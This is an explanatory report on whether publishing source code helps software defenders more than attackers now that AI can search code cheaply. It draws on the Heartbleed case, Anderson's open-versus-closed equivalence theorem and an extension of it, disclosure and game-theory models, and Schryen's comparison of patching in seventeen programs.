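# Does open code still help defenders more than attackers now that AI can read it cheaply?

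## What is the claim that open code is safer?

Programmers write software as source code, which is text that a trained person can read and change. A program called a compiler turns that text into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Anyone may read the source code of open-source software, such as Linux and the Firefox browser. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the formal definition, also requires permission to modify the code and pass it on, but public access to the code matters most for security. The owner of closed-source software, such as Microsoft Windows, keeps the source code private and usually ships only the binary.

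Since the late 1990s, advocates of open source have argued that public code is safer because many people can look for its mistakes and fix them. Opponents reply that attackers can read it too. For most of that time, the dispute was about how many people read public code, how good they were at it, and which side they worked for. Now AI systems can read code for security flaws very cheaply, and both sides can use them. The dispute also extends to AI models themselves, because their developers must decide how much of their own work to publish.

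### One flaw from start to finish

A bug is a mistake that makes a program behave in a way its designers did not intend. A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker can use to break the program's security. *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (Schryen, 2011) describes the usual life of a vulnerability. A programmer introduces it, nearly always by accident, and people later discover, publish and repair it. The repair, or patch, can introduce a new vulnerability, which starts the cycle again.

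Heartbleed, a flaw in the open-source library OpenSSL, went through all of these stages, and *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) dates them. A library is code that other programs use, and web servers use OpenSSL to encrypt their traffic. On 31 December 2011 the project added a feature called the heartbeat, which lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the same message back. The new code never compared the stated length with the real one. Anyone could send a message of a few bytes, claim that it was about 64 kilobytes long, and receive those few bytes followed by whatever lay next to them in the server's memory, which could be passwords, private messages or the server's own encryption keys. The programmer, Robin Seggelmann, later explained that he had "missed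 validating a variable containing a length", as Slashdot's *Heartbleed Coder* reported. The colleague who reviewed his change also missed the error.

The flawed version reached users on 14 March 2012 and was in public view for two years before Neel Mehta, a security engineer at Google, found the flaw on 21 March 2014. Google repaired its own servers the same day and told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. It was following a custom called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the software's owner first and publishes the details after a set period, often 90 days, so that a fix is ready before attackers hear of the flaw. On 2 April engineers at the security firm Codenomicon found the same flaw independently (a rediscovery) and reported it to Finland's national cyber security centre. Once the OpenSSL team knew that two groups had found the flaw, they released a fixed version on 7 April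 and a public advisory less than three hours later. The fix discards any heartbeat message whose stated length is greater than its real one.

Heartbleed's vulnerability lifetime, the time from a flaw entering the code to its being fixed, was thus a little over two years and three months. Heartbleed also has a CVE record, an entry in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The catalogue gives each disclosed vulnerability a standard identifier so that people know they mean the same flaw, and Heartbleed's is CVE-2014-0160. It was given a second number because Codenomicon found it separately, but on its page about the flaw, *The Heartbleed Bug*, the firm asks people not to use that number.

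Before 1 April 2014, Heartbleed was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's owner does not know about or that attackers use before a fix exists. From 7 April it was an N-day, a vulnerability that is public but not yet fixed on every machine. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed, and for Heartbleed it was long. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that the flaw initially affected between 24% and 55% of encrypted sites in the web's top million. Attacks began less than 24 hours after the announcement and came from almost 700 sources. All but five of the hundred biggest sites had the fix within that first day, but 11% of encrypted sites in the top million were still vulnerable after two days and 3% after almost two months. Some large suppliers of affected equipment, including Cisco and Juniper, had no advance warning. Installing the patch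 was not enough, because a server might already have leaked its key. Of the sites still vulnerable 48 hours after disclosure, only 10% replaced their security certificates in the following month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the replacement useless.

### Linus's law

The best-known argument for public code comes from Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, a 1997 essay on how volunteers around the world built Linux. Raymond contrasts the cathedral style, in which a small group works in seclusion and rarely releases its program, with the bazaar style, in which the project releases constantly and lets anyone send in corrections. He explains why the bazaar works in his eighth rule, which says that given "a large enough beta-tester and co-developer base", nearly any problem "will be characterized quickly and the fix obvious to someone". He shortened this to "Given enough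 eyeballs, all bugs are shallow" and named it Linus's law after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux.

The argument behind the slogan is that one mistake in the code can produce several symptoms, some much easier to trace back to the mistake than others. A lone programmer may well start with a hard one. If many people each start from whatever symptom they happened to notice, one of them will probably have an easy one, and the others can stop once that person reports the cause. Readable source code helps because users can report a boundary error on a particular line instead of only describing what went wrong on the screen. Raymond recognized that a crowd would do the same work many times over, but thought this was almost never a problem in the Linux world.

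Raymond's argument was about bugs in general, not security in particular. The eyeballs in his essay belong to testers and co-developers who want the program to work, and he doesn't discuss attackers. That makes it harder than it looks to conclude that code with fewer bugs is safer. People run into ordinary bugs while using a program, so Raymond could expect more users to find more of them. Nobody ran into Heartbleed that way, because normal software states the right length, so someone had to go looking for it. An unreported vulnerability is also more dangerous than an unreported ordinary bug, because the person who found it may be planning to exploit it.

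### Kerckhoffs's principle

Raymond's essay discusses security in one passage. Users of his mail program, fetchmail, had asked him to scramble the passwords in its settings file. He refused because anyone who could read the file could also extract the unscrambling routine from fetchmail, and he concluded that "a security system is only as secure as its secret". This idea is much older than open source. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* listed the requirements for a military cipher. Cryptographers still follow one of them, that a cipher must stay safe even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, by the security researcher Ross Anderson, describes this principle as an earlier form of Raymond's claim. Advocates of open source often use the principle to support their case.

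Kerckhoffs's principle supports the case for open code less than advocates of open code suppose. The principle advises designers about which secrets to rely on. A key is a good secret because its owner knows what it is, can guard it and can change it if it leaks. An unknown mistake in a program is also a secret, but the owner cannot guard or change it without knowing that it exists, and nothing in the principle implies that publishing the code will reveal it. The principle does not require publication either, since a designer can assume that the enemy knows how a system works and still keep the design private.

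Heartbleed is an example of this gap. Codenomicon's engineers said the mistake was in OpenSSL's implementation, the particular code written to carry out the published encryption protocol TLS, and not in the design of TLS itself. The mistake leaked keys, the one thing that has to stay secret if the rest is to be public.

Keeping flaws secret also has some value. A commentator at CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, called a system brittle if it depends mainly on nobody learning of a vulnerability, but granted that obscurity gives some protection because it makes attackers do more work. The case for open code therefore depends on what readers do with the code.

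### Who reads public code?

In April 2000 Elias Levy, who had run the security mailing list Bugtraq, argued that hardly anyone reads open code. His example, in the extract printed in Linux Today's *Wide Open Source*, was Trusted Information Systems, which gave customers the source code of its Gauntlet firewall expecting them to check it. Very few ever sent in a report. "Nobody, it seems, is reading the source," Levy concluded. Gauntlet is a weak test, because its code went only to customers, who had little reason to work unpaid on someone else's product. John Viega had better evidence from his own work. In Datamation's *The Myth of Open Source Security*, he described glaring holes that he had left in Mailman, an open-source program for running mailing lists. They let an attacker into the underlying operating system and stayed there for three years, though anyone with a text-search command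 and a little knowledge of security could have found them in seconds. Viega worried that talk of many eyeballs had made people trust code that no one had checked.

Much of the web depended on OpenSSL, but it too had few people to check its code. It had one full-time developer and about $2,000 a year in donations, according to *Heartbleed highlights a contradiction in the web*, a New York Times report carried by Business Standard. Ben Laurie, an OpenSSL volunteer, had once audited the code for the US defence research agency DARPA. The audit took him a year, and by 2014 no volunteer had that much time. Raymond said of Heartbleed that "there weren't any eyeballs". His law requires *enough* eyeballs, so Heartbleed doesn't strictly contradict it. But that condition makes the law hard to use, because a company choosing between two programs cannot see how many people have read either of them.

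The other early objection is that attackers read public code as well. Anderson quoted opponents of free software who argued that hackers have "also had the opportunity to study the software closely", and Levy pointed to holes in open-source programs that became known only when investigators found an intruder's tools on a machine. The two objections reinforce each other, because criminals may be a program's only careful readers if they profit from reading its code and volunteers get nothing for it.

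Heartbleed does not support that. Both parties known to have found it were defenders, and Durumeric and colleagues, who checked traffic records from four sites, found no attacks before the announcement. That is a small sample, and an attacker with a few chosen targets could have escaped notice. Still, Heartbleed is a better example of code being read too little than of attackers reading it first. Anderson argued in 2002 that, under idealised conditions, opening a system speeds up attackers and defenders equally.

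### What AI changes

When Raymond first wrote down his law, Torvalds corrected him on one point, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it, and that "finding it is the bigger challenge". For two decades the evidence supported him. Schneier on Security's *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure* (2020) cited figures from GitHub, the code-hosting company, showing that vulnerabilities in open-source projects could go unnoticed for more than four years on average, and that a fix then usually followed in just over a month. Finding them was slow because it needed the patient attention of skilled people.

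AI supplies that attention cheaply. In 2026 the blog Open Source Security reported that people who point language models at open-source projects find vulnerabilities everywhere they look, in large and small projects. The blog concluded from this that nobody had been reading the code before. That is slightly overstated, since Mehta had been reading it, but it is probably true of most projects.

AI has reduced the work of finding a vulnerability more than the work that follows. A maintainer, the person in charge of a project, has to decide whether a report is true, whether it is new and how much it matters. Then someone has to write a fix that breaks nothing else, obtain a CVE record, warn other projects that use the same code, and publish an advisory with the new version. AI can draft the fix and some of the paperwork, but it cannot make the owners of several million servers install the fix.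 That can take a long time, as it did with Heartbleed, even though the Heartbleed fix was a single length check.

In May 2026 Torvalds wrote that AI reports had made Linux's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people kept finding the same things with the same tools; GamingOnLinux's *Linux head says AI tools are great but they're making the security* (2026) quotes the message at length. Raymond could dismiss this kind of duplicated work because his testers were people with different habits and tools, so their searches overlapped little. Searches by copies of a few AI models overlap a great deal. According to new Linux documentation that Slashdot quoted, several researchers using AI regularly find the same bug at once, often on the same day, whereas Heartbleed's two discoverers found it twelve days apart.

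### Code, flaws and fixes

People who argue about openness often conflate publishing source code, publishing a known vulnerability, and publishing a fix. Publishing source code lets everyone search it for flaws without identifying any. Publishing a known vulnerability shows everyone where a flaw is. Attackers can exploit it at once, while defenders who have no fix can only work around it, as OpenSSL's users could by rebuilding the library without the heartbeat feature. Publishing a fix gives defenders the remedy but also shows attackers which lines contained the flaw. Schryen listed this as one reason a vendor may leave a flaw unrepaired.

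The decision to publish a system's code is separate from the decision to disclose its flaws. Cash machines are closed systems, but their flaws became public in February 2003. Citibank had gone to court to stop Anderson and two colleagues from reporting them, and the three published their attacks in the days before the hearing. People downloaded the report more than 110,000 times. In March 2014, OpenSSL's code was open to all, but Google kept a flaw in it secret and ran a fix that the rest of the web did not have. Linux has published its code since 1991, and in May 2026 Torvalds changed how it treats known flaws. He wrote that bugs found with AI are "pretty much by definition not secret", so he saw no point in handling them on a private list.

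## Does opening a system help one side more in theory?

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Anderson claimed that opening a system speeds up attackers and defenders equally. This claim is a theorem, so it depends on its assumptions being true. He derived it from reliability growth theory, which engineers use to predict how dependable a program becomes as they test it and remove its bugs. He called a system open or closed according to how hard it is to find a flaw in it, so the theorem covers hardware as well as source code.

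### The equivalence theorem

Suppose that a program contains many bugs and that a tester tries random inputs. Let E_i be the chance that a single test sets off bug i. The chance that the bug survives t tests is (1 − E_i)^t, which is very close to e^(−E_i t) when E_i is small. A bug that survives has a chance E_i of causing a failure on the next test. Adding up all the bugs gives the expected failure rate after t tests:

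E(t) = Σ E_i e^(−E_i t)

In security, a failure is a test that finds a vulnerability, so E(t) is also an attacker's success rate per unit of search. (Anderson's main text omits the factor E_i in front of the exponential. His appendix includes it, and the result depends on it.)

How much a bug adds to this sum depends on how hard it is to find. After 1,000 tests, a bug with a one-in-ten chance per test has almost certainly gone. A bug with a one-in-a-billion chance is almost certainly still there, but it will hardly ever matter. The bugs that matter most are those with a chance of about 1/t, here one in a thousand, and each of them adds about 0.37/t to the failure rate. No bug can add more than that, so N bugs together cannot push the rate above 0.37N/t. Bishop and Bloomfield proved in 1996 that the worst case has this form. Brady, Anderson and Ball argued three years later that, up to a constant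 factor, it is also the case to expect:

E(t) ≈ K/t

K is a constant that depends on how good the code was originally, with a lower K meaning better code. The approximation holds only if some bugs are much harder to find than others, with roughly as many bugs that a test has between a one in 1,000 and a one in 10,000 chance of finding as in the next tenfold range. Then, however long testing has lasted, some of the remaining bugs are of about the right difficulty to be found next. Progress is slow because halving the failure rate takes as much additional testing as everyone has done so far.

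Now suppose that searchers cannot see the source code and need λ (lambda) times as many tests to find each bug. Every E_i becomes E_i/λ. If everyone, including all the earlier testers, has worked under that handicap, the failure rate is

Σ (E_i/λ) e^(−E_i t/λ) ≈ (1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

When the code is closed, an attacker's next test is λ times less likely to hit any given bug, but earlier testers were also slower and left more bugs behind, so the two effects cancel. In Anderson's example, λ is 5. A bug that took ten minutes to find now takes almost an hour, and one that took 42 minutes takes over three hours, but the product still needs 10,000 hours of testing before it will run for 10,000 hours between failures. Anderson cited an estimate by Fenton and Neil that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature systems. That estimate is much older than AI tools for reading binaries.

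If the earlier testers had the source and the attacker does not, the λs do not cancel. Past testing counts in full while the attacker is still λ times slower, so the rate is K/(λt). Every closed-source company would like to be in that position, but Anderson thought few would stay in it for long, because outsiders without the source do most of the testing of a commercial product. A few dozen employees may test it for months, but tens of thousands of beta testers would soon outdo them even if λ were 100.

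Many readers took the theorem to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones. In reply, Anderson compared it to the revenue equivalence theorem in economics, which shows that under ideal conditions every well-behaved kind of auction raises the same amount of money. But governments that auctioned mobile-phone spectrum raised very different sums after small changes in the rules, because real bidders did not behave ideally. Anderson argued that people can use such a theorem to find which of its conditions fail in practice.

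### How the symmetry breaks

The theorem assumes that a program has many independent bugs, that testers find them at random, and that the owner fixes each one immediately without reintroducing old ones. Anderson listed fourteen ways real systems depart from this ideal.

The number and spread of the bugs matter most, because the λs cancel only when the failure rate follows K/t. In a program with a single vulnerability, one test in 1,000 might find it with the source and one in 4,000 without it. After 100 tests, the flaw is probably still there either way, and an attacker with the source is almost four times as likely to find it on the next try. After 10,000 tests, open testing has almost certainly removed the flaw, but closed testing has left about an 8% chance that it remains, so an attacker's next try is about 450 times as likely to find it in the closed program.

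Anderson described the opposite extreme, a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find. An attacker needs only about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who searches for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, with a one in a thousand chance that the attacker's is among them, so the search only raises the attacker's time from 1,000 hours to 1,001. Hiding the source of such a system is a good idea. With a λ of 4, the attacker needs another 3,000 hours, and the defender loses almost nothing because the defender's search was achieving almost nothing.

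So the theorem describes a middle case. Openness does better when testing can find nearly all the flaws, and secrecy does better when testing can find only a small fraction of them. Security researchers have long disagreed about which of these cases real software resembles, a dispute Dan Geer framed as whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) claim to settle it with a program that has infinitely many vulnerabilities because it keeps writing new flawed modules forever. That does not help here, because the owner of an ordinary program wants to know how many flaws are in the code already shipped.

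Testers try what interests them or what their equipment makes easy, rather than searching at random, so a program that seems reliable after long testing by one person often fails quickly when a second person tests it. The same applies to AI. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) argues that an AI attacker's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that none exists, since another attacker, human or AI, may search elsewhere. Attackers who have the source can also see which code is new, and new code has the most bugs. Anderson compared attackers to bandits in the Wild West, who can concentrate on any one bank while the sheriff has to defend them all. Volunteers are unlikely to study the smartcard drivers in Linux as closely as a hostile government might. He also saw a limit to this argument, because if flaws are distributed at random, attackers gain nothing by concentrating on one part of the code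 rather than another.

Bugs are often related, which can help either side. Once attackers understood stack overflows, in which too much input overwrites neighbouring memory, they could try oversized inputs on one program after another. Defenders later built tools to counter the whole class of bugs. Banks fared worse with the processors that protect cash-machine PINs. For about 20 years, few people outside the payment industry paid attention to them. Researchers then published the first attacks in late 2000, many more followed, and the technology became largely ineffective.

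The assumption of immediate repair is the least realistic. IBM used to fix a bug in its mainframe operating systems the eighth time someone reported it. Companies delay because fixes cost money to test and distribute, because a ship date is near, or because a patch would embarrass managers who had promised perfect security. The US government has preferred to hear of some flaws first, so that its agencies could exploit them for a while. Users delay too, since an update may break something they need. A test adds to t only if it leads to a fix, so a company that ignores its bug reports gains nothing from having many testers. Opening the code can even make delays worse for a time, because better-equipped testers report more bugs and the company's staff have to deal with all of them. New features may also add flaws as fast as repairs remove them.

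Openness may also change K and t. Programmers who expect strangers to read their code may write it more carefully, which lowers K, and Linux users may be better at reporting faults than Windows users who just restart the machine. When Anderson wrote, Windows and Linux each had about 50 reported vulnerabilities a year. Windows had perhaps 10 to 20 times as many users, so with equal K and equally useful testing it should have been 10 to 20 times as reliable. He inferred that better code and better testing had offset Linux's smaller number of users. However, reported vulnerabilities are a poor measure of reliability because they also depend on how many people look for them.

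### Adding the owner's own testing

Anderson could treat a company's private testing as a small first phase because skilled employees were expensive. With AI, a company can buy far more testing. This report keeps his assumptions but extends his analysis to separate the owner's testing from outsiders' testing. The owner does T_D units of testing and always has the source. Outsiders do T_O units and have the source only if the code is open.

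If the code is open, all testing counts in full, and an attacker's success rate per unit of search is

K/(T_D + T_O)

If the code is closed, the outsiders' testing is worth only T_O/λ. The attacker, who also lacks the source, is λ times slower, so the rate is

(1/λ) × K/(T_D + T_O/λ) = K/(λT_D + T_O)

With no private testing (T_D = 0) the two rates are equal, which is Anderson's theorem. With any private testing, and the same amount of outside testing, the closed program is safer. To make up for this, openness has to attract extra outside testing, and the amount must be more than

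(λ − 1)T_D

Suppose that the owner has done 1,000 units of testing, outsiders have done 2,000, and λ is 4. An attacker's success rate is K/3,000 against the open program and K/6,000 against the closed one. Openness wins only if it brings in more than 3,000 extra units of outside testing that leads to fixes. AI can move this threshold in both directions:

| Situation | Owner's testing (T_D) | λ | Extra outside testing needed |
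|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 4 | 3,000 |
| AI makes binaries easier to search | 1,000 | 1.5 | 500 |
| AI also multiplies the owner's testing by ten | 10,000 | 1.5 | 5,000 |

The last figure is less daunting if outsiders have the same tools. If AI lets everyone do ten times as much testing for the same effort, 5,000 units take as much effort as 500 did before. But the open project is at a serious disadvantage if the closed project's owner can afford much more AI than the volunteers can.

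A lower λ also makes secrecy matter less. With a λ of 1.5 and the original amounts of testing, the attacker's success rate is K/3,000 against the open program and K/3,500 against the closed one, so secrecy cuts it by only a seventh instead of a half.

These formulas assume that λ has always had its present value, and a sudden fall is much worse for closed code. If outsiders did their 2,000 units of testing when λ was 4, that work was equivalent to only 500 units with the source. With the owner's 1,000 units, the program has had 1,500 units of effective testing. An attacker who arrives with a new AI tool and a λ of 1.5 has a success rate of K/(1.5 × 1,500), or K/2,250. The closed program is now easier to attack than the open one, because secrecy slowed its honest testers for years and no longer slows the attacker much. The owner can make the closed program as hard to attack as the open one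 by doing 500 more units of testing before the attacker arrives.

The extended model also has weaknesses. It counts every unit of testing as equally useful, but ten volunteers who run the same AI model on the same code and find the same bug, as already happens with Linux, contribute little more than one volunteer would. It also uses the same K for public and private code. In the original example, openness would break even without extra testers only if public code were twice as good as private code (half the K). The model also leaves out timing. In that example, publishing previously closed code makes the attacker's success rate four times as high on the first day, raising it from K/6,000 to K/1,500, because the outsiders did their 2,000 units of testing without the source and that work counts as only 500. Getting back to K/6,000 would take 4,500 more units of testing, and the extra testers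 may take years to come or may never come.

### Equal gains and head starts

In Anderson's model, if AI multiplies the total effort of attackers and defenders by the same factor, attackers find flaws at the same rate as before. Suppose that defenders have done 10,000 units of testing on an open program and that attackers search for 100 units a month. The attackers can expect to find 100 × K/10,000 = K/100 flaws a month, or one every two months if K is 50. If both sides' effort is ten times as large, they can expect to find 1,000 × K/100,000, which is still K/100. The comparison between open and closed code does not change either, because it depends on λ and on the ratio of T_D to T_O.

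But if both sides improve equally and at the same time, attackers benefit more at first, because AI does not multiply the testing that people did before it existed. If both become ten times as productive today, attackers search 1,000 units a month in code that has had only 10,000 units of testing, and can expect to find K/10 flaws a month, or five if K is 50. To bring that rate back to its earlier level, defenders have to raise total testing to 100,000 units. At 2,000 units a month, up from 200, the extra 90,000 will take them almost four years.

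A head start can prevent this or make it worse. If defenders get the tool early and do the 90,000 units of work before attackers have it, attackers never get a period of easy finds. If attackers get it first, they find ten times as many flaws as before while defenders still work at the old speed.

Two other models give different answers about equal gains because they make assumptions that Anderson did not. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) assumes that attacks can grow by themselves, and the expected number of exploits stays finite only if defenders both discover and patch flaws faster than attacks grow. Initially, attacks grow at a net rate of 0.15, while defenders discover flaws at a rate of 0.25 and patch them at an effective rate of 0.20. Doubling both sides' capabilities raises discovery to 0.50 and patching to 1.20, but raises the growth of attacks to 0.55. A net rate is the difference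 between two quantities, so doubling the larger one can more than double the net rate. Although patching is still much faster than the growth of attacks, discovery is now slower, so the expected number of exploits has no limit.

A limited supply of flaws has the opposite effect. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises an analysis by Garfinkel and Dafoe of what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a program that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws. If both sides search enough, the defender finds the last one and further effort by the attacker is useless. Anderson's formula stops applying before that point, since K/t never reaches zero. Software that never changed would eventually get there, but most software does change, and each new version brings new flaws.

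### Who comes to look

An owner can use the threshold (λ − 1)T_D to work out how much extra testing openness must attract, but not whether it will attract any, or from whom. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) uses game theory to model hackers choosing which system to examine. Good hackers report what they find and bad ones exploit it. Examining an open system is free, while examining a closed one has a cost, k. Both kinds of hacker are equally skilled, but bad ones tend to value a find more, because selling or exploiting a vulnerability usually pays far better than reporting it.

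Suppose that finding a flaw first is worth 10 to a bad hacker and 3 to a good one, and that k is 2. If a hacker's chance of being first is 40 percentage points higher in the closed system because it is less crowded, moving there gains the bad hacker 4 and the good hacker 1.2. Only the bad hacker's gain exceeds k, so only the bad hacker will move. Closed systems thus deter good hackers more than bad ones, so anyone who finds a flaw in one is more likely to be bad. With enough hackers, this raises the overall chance that a bad one finds a flaw first. Park and Park calculated how many hackers are enough, assuming that one in five is bad. The number was below 100 in 48 of the 54 settings they tried, but it rose to about 4,300 when the two kinds of hacker had nearly the same motives and a closed system was hard to examine.

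This is a good argument that openness improves the mix of people who look, but it does not show that open systems are safer overall. The model assumes that the owner does no testing (T_D is zero), which leaves out the main advantage of closed code. Secrecy can also work if examining the closed system costs more than half of what a find is worth to a bad hacker, because the system may then attract nobody. Finally, the proof assumes that looking at open code is free for at least some good hackers. It may not hold if everyone has to pay even a little, as people do when they run an AI model over a large program.

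Park and Park think AI would strengthen their result if it made exploits easier to build, or if good hackers became discouraged because nobody fixed what they reported. But AI can also lower k. If closed systems become almost as easy to examine as open ones, good hackers have less reason to avoid them, and the difference between open and closed systems shrinks.

### What each side learns

All these models concern flaws that nobody has found yet. Peter Swire, a law professor, asked more broadly when disclosing anything about a defence makes it stronger. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) concluded that the programmers' saying "there is no security through obscurity" and the soldiers' saying "loose lips sink ships" are both "often wrong". His model, summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, sorts cases by how much disclosure helps attackers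 and how much it helps defenders.

| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain | Open source |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military | Information sharing |

Disclosure makes no difference when everyone already knows the facts. It helps defenders when they can use the information to improve their design and attackers learn little from it, and it hurts them when only attackers learn something. When both sides would learn a lot, as from a warning about a new kind of attack, defenders do best to share the information only among themselves, if they can keep it from attackers.

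Swire explains the disagreement between programmers and soldiers mainly by how often an attack can be repeated. *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire 2001), an earlier draft of the theory, gives the example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit may well catch the first intruder who comes down the path, but it will not catch one who has survived it or anyone that survivor has told. People died attacking walled cities, and an attack could fail for good, but a hacker can probe a firewall thousands of times at almost no cost, or buy several copies of a program and ruin all but one. Hackers can then tell the world what worked. Hiding a trick therefore helps only while each attack is in effect the first one. Cryptographers publish their methods and hide their keys for the same reason, since every new key gives the attacker a new problem. Surveillance is an exception among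 computer defences, because an intruder can be filmed many times without learning where the camera is.

The owner's ability to pass on a fix also matters. An army can tell its soldiers about a weakness and order them to correct it. The maker of a popular program has millions of unknown users, cannot give them orders, and cannot warn them without also warning attackers. Swire concluded that disclosure helps defenders more in the software maker's situation.

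The model is hard to apply because it ranks effects as high or low without measuring them. Shostack (2004) objected in *Swire on Disclosure* that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn and dangerous to guess too low, and Swire agreed. Shostack also pointed out that nobody outside the underground trade in vulnerabilities knows how well that trade spreads information. Publishing a flaw does little harm if attackers already know of it, but defenders can seldom tell whether attackers know.

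The person who dug the pit in Swire's model also knows where it is, whereas most software owners do not know where their vulnerabilities are. His model is therefore a better guide to disclosing known flaws and defences than to opening code, for which Anderson's is more useful. Swire's point about repeated attacks still bears on Anderson's λ, the factor by which hiding the source makes bugs harder to find. Attackers can learn about a closed program by probing it repeatedly, so the easier probing is, the smaller λ becomes and the less secrecy helps the defender.

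How far this applies depends on where the program runs. In an exchange with Swire on a mailing list, the security researcher Dave Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as many times as necessary. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, quotes Swire's answer that this is not so when the software runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it. An attacker with a copy of the program can examine it in private for as long as they can fund the search, while one who can only send requests to a company's server has to work at the speed the company allows and may be noticed.

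Swire's draft named another modest benefit of secrecy, which depended on most attackers having limited skill. Many followed someone else's step-by-step instructions, and if step 23 failed, they did not know why and gave up. An AI model that can work out why step 23 failed removes much of that benefit.

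## Before AI, were flaws in open code found and fixed sooner?

According to Anderson's theorem, open and closed programs are equally hard to attack in an ideal world. The best test of whether this holds in practice would compare open programs with closed ones that do the same job, recording when each vulnerability entered the code, when somebody found it and when a fix came out. Outsiders cannot run that test, because the owner of a closed program rarely discloses when a flaw entered the code or when anyone first noticed it.

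Researchers have had to rely on what they can measure from outside, such as how often flaws become public, how many are patched and how soon attacks follow. Open code is the only kind for which they have been able to estimate how long large numbers of flaws survive. All of this evidence comes from before AI could read code cheaply, and the newest data ends in January 2025.

### Seventeen programs side by side

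Schryen compared eight open and nine closed programs, all widely used, in six groups: browsers, email programs, web servers, office software, operating systems and databases. He collected their flaws from entries up to January 2009 in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, which adds details such as severity to CVE records. He then searched vendors' websites and security databases by hand for a patch for each flaw.

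For each program, he divided the number of days since its release by the number of vulnerabilities published in that time, which gives the average interval between disclosures. He also worked out what share of the published flaws still had no patch that he could find at the end of February 2009. Four of the groups contain one closed and one open program each:

| Program | Code | Days between disclosures | Flaws without a patch |
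|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer 7 | Closed | 13.29 | 66% |
| Firefox 2 | Open | 5.16 | 20% |
| Outlook Express 6 | Closed | 120.73 | 65% |
| Thunderbird 1 | Open | 13.79 | 5% |
| IIS 5 (web server) | Closed | 40.90 | 48% |
| Apache 2 (web server) | Open | 40.63 | 26% |
| Microsoft Office 2003 | Closed | 19.22 | 4% |
| OpenOffice 2 | Open | 63.16 | 21% |

Neither open nor closed software consistently had shorter intervals between disclosures. Flaws became public more often in the open browser and email program than in their closed counterparts, less often in the open office software, and almost equally often in the two web servers. Among the databases, the closed Oracle 10g had the shortest interval, at 30 days, and IBM's DB2, also closed, had the longest, at 136, with the open MySQL and PostgreSQL in between. Among the operating systems, Apple's Mac OS X had the shortest interval, at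 under five days, followed by two versions of Linux and then two of Windows.

Schryen also compared how serious the flaws were, using the database's scale from 0 to 10. In the typical open program about 30% of the flaws scored 7 or more, against about 46% in the typical closed one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about six times in a hundred (p = 0.06), which just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, so Schryen concluded that the two kinds of software do not differ significantly. With only 17 programs, though, the test could easily have missed a real difference, so his result shouldn't be taken as evidence that none exists.

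Open code also looks better on patching, though closed programs varied widely. The typical open program had no patch for 17.6% of its published flaws, compared with 30.4% for the typical closed program. Six of the nine closed programs came from Microsoft, which left two thirds of Internet Explorer's flaws unpatched but only 4% of Office's. Apple left under 7% unpatched and Oracle under 13%, both better than the typical open program. Microsoft also chose which flaws to fix. The Internet Explorer flaws it patched had a median severity of 9.3, compared with 5.0 for those it left unpatched.

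Schryen therefore attributed the differences in patching to each vendor's policy and not to whether its code was open. Schryen (2009), in *A comprehensive and comparative analysis of the patching behavior*, an earlier paper, had reached the same conclusion. He did allow open source one advantage, which is that it seems to prevent "extremely bad" patching. None of the open programs came near Internet Explorer's 66%. (The published table has a misprint for Red Hat Linux, giving 79 unpatched flaws out of 264 but a share of 14.77%, which would fit 39. Even 79 would be only 30%.)

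Schryen also compared the two styles of development described in Raymond's essay. Three of the open programs, including Firefox and Debian Linux, followed the bazaar style, and the other five, including Apache, followed the more tightly controlled cathedral style. Schryen saw no difference between the two groups in how disclosures built up over time. Eight programs are far too few to settle whether a crowd of contributors makes a difference, but a very large effect might have shown up.

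A more basic limit of the study is that Schryen did not measure how long it took to find or fix flaws. He measured how often flaws became public and whether a patch ever appeared. He chose not to calculate the time from disclosure to patch because the database's dates were too unreliable. For example, the first ten flaws in Oracle 10g all entered the database on 4 August 2004, 202 days after the program's release, and Schryen thought it likely that people had found them much earlier.

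### What a count of flaws measures

The number of published flaws depends on how many flaws the code contains, what share of them people find, and what share of those the owner makes public. Suppose program A has 100 flaws, people find half of them, and the owner publishes all of those, for a public count of 50. Program B has 400 flaws, people find a fifth of them, and the owner publishes half of those and quietly fixes the rest, for a public count of 40. B has 320 undiscovered flaws and A has only 50, even though B's lower public count makes it look slightly safer.

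This is why both sides can use the same numbers. Schryen counted 167 published flaws in Firefox 2 and 74 in Internet Explorer 7. An opponent of open source can say that Firefox was worse code. A supporter can say that more people were reading Firefox's code and so found more flaws, as Linus's law predicts, or that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, was more honest about what it found. The counts don't show which explanation is right.

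Other evidence suggests that how soon flaws are found depends heavily on how much attention a program gets. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010) examined popular open and closed programs, some with up to ten years of data, from the release of each version to its fourth published vulnerability. How quickly these first flaws appeared depended much more on factors outside the software than on the software itself. A program with few early disclosures may therefore be well written, or people may not yet have learned how to attack it.

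Software owners also differ in which flaws they disclose. Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) note in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* that vendors sometimes fix a flaw without disclosing it, and that this is more common with proprietary software. If so, counts of disclosed flaws make proprietary software look better than it is, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much.

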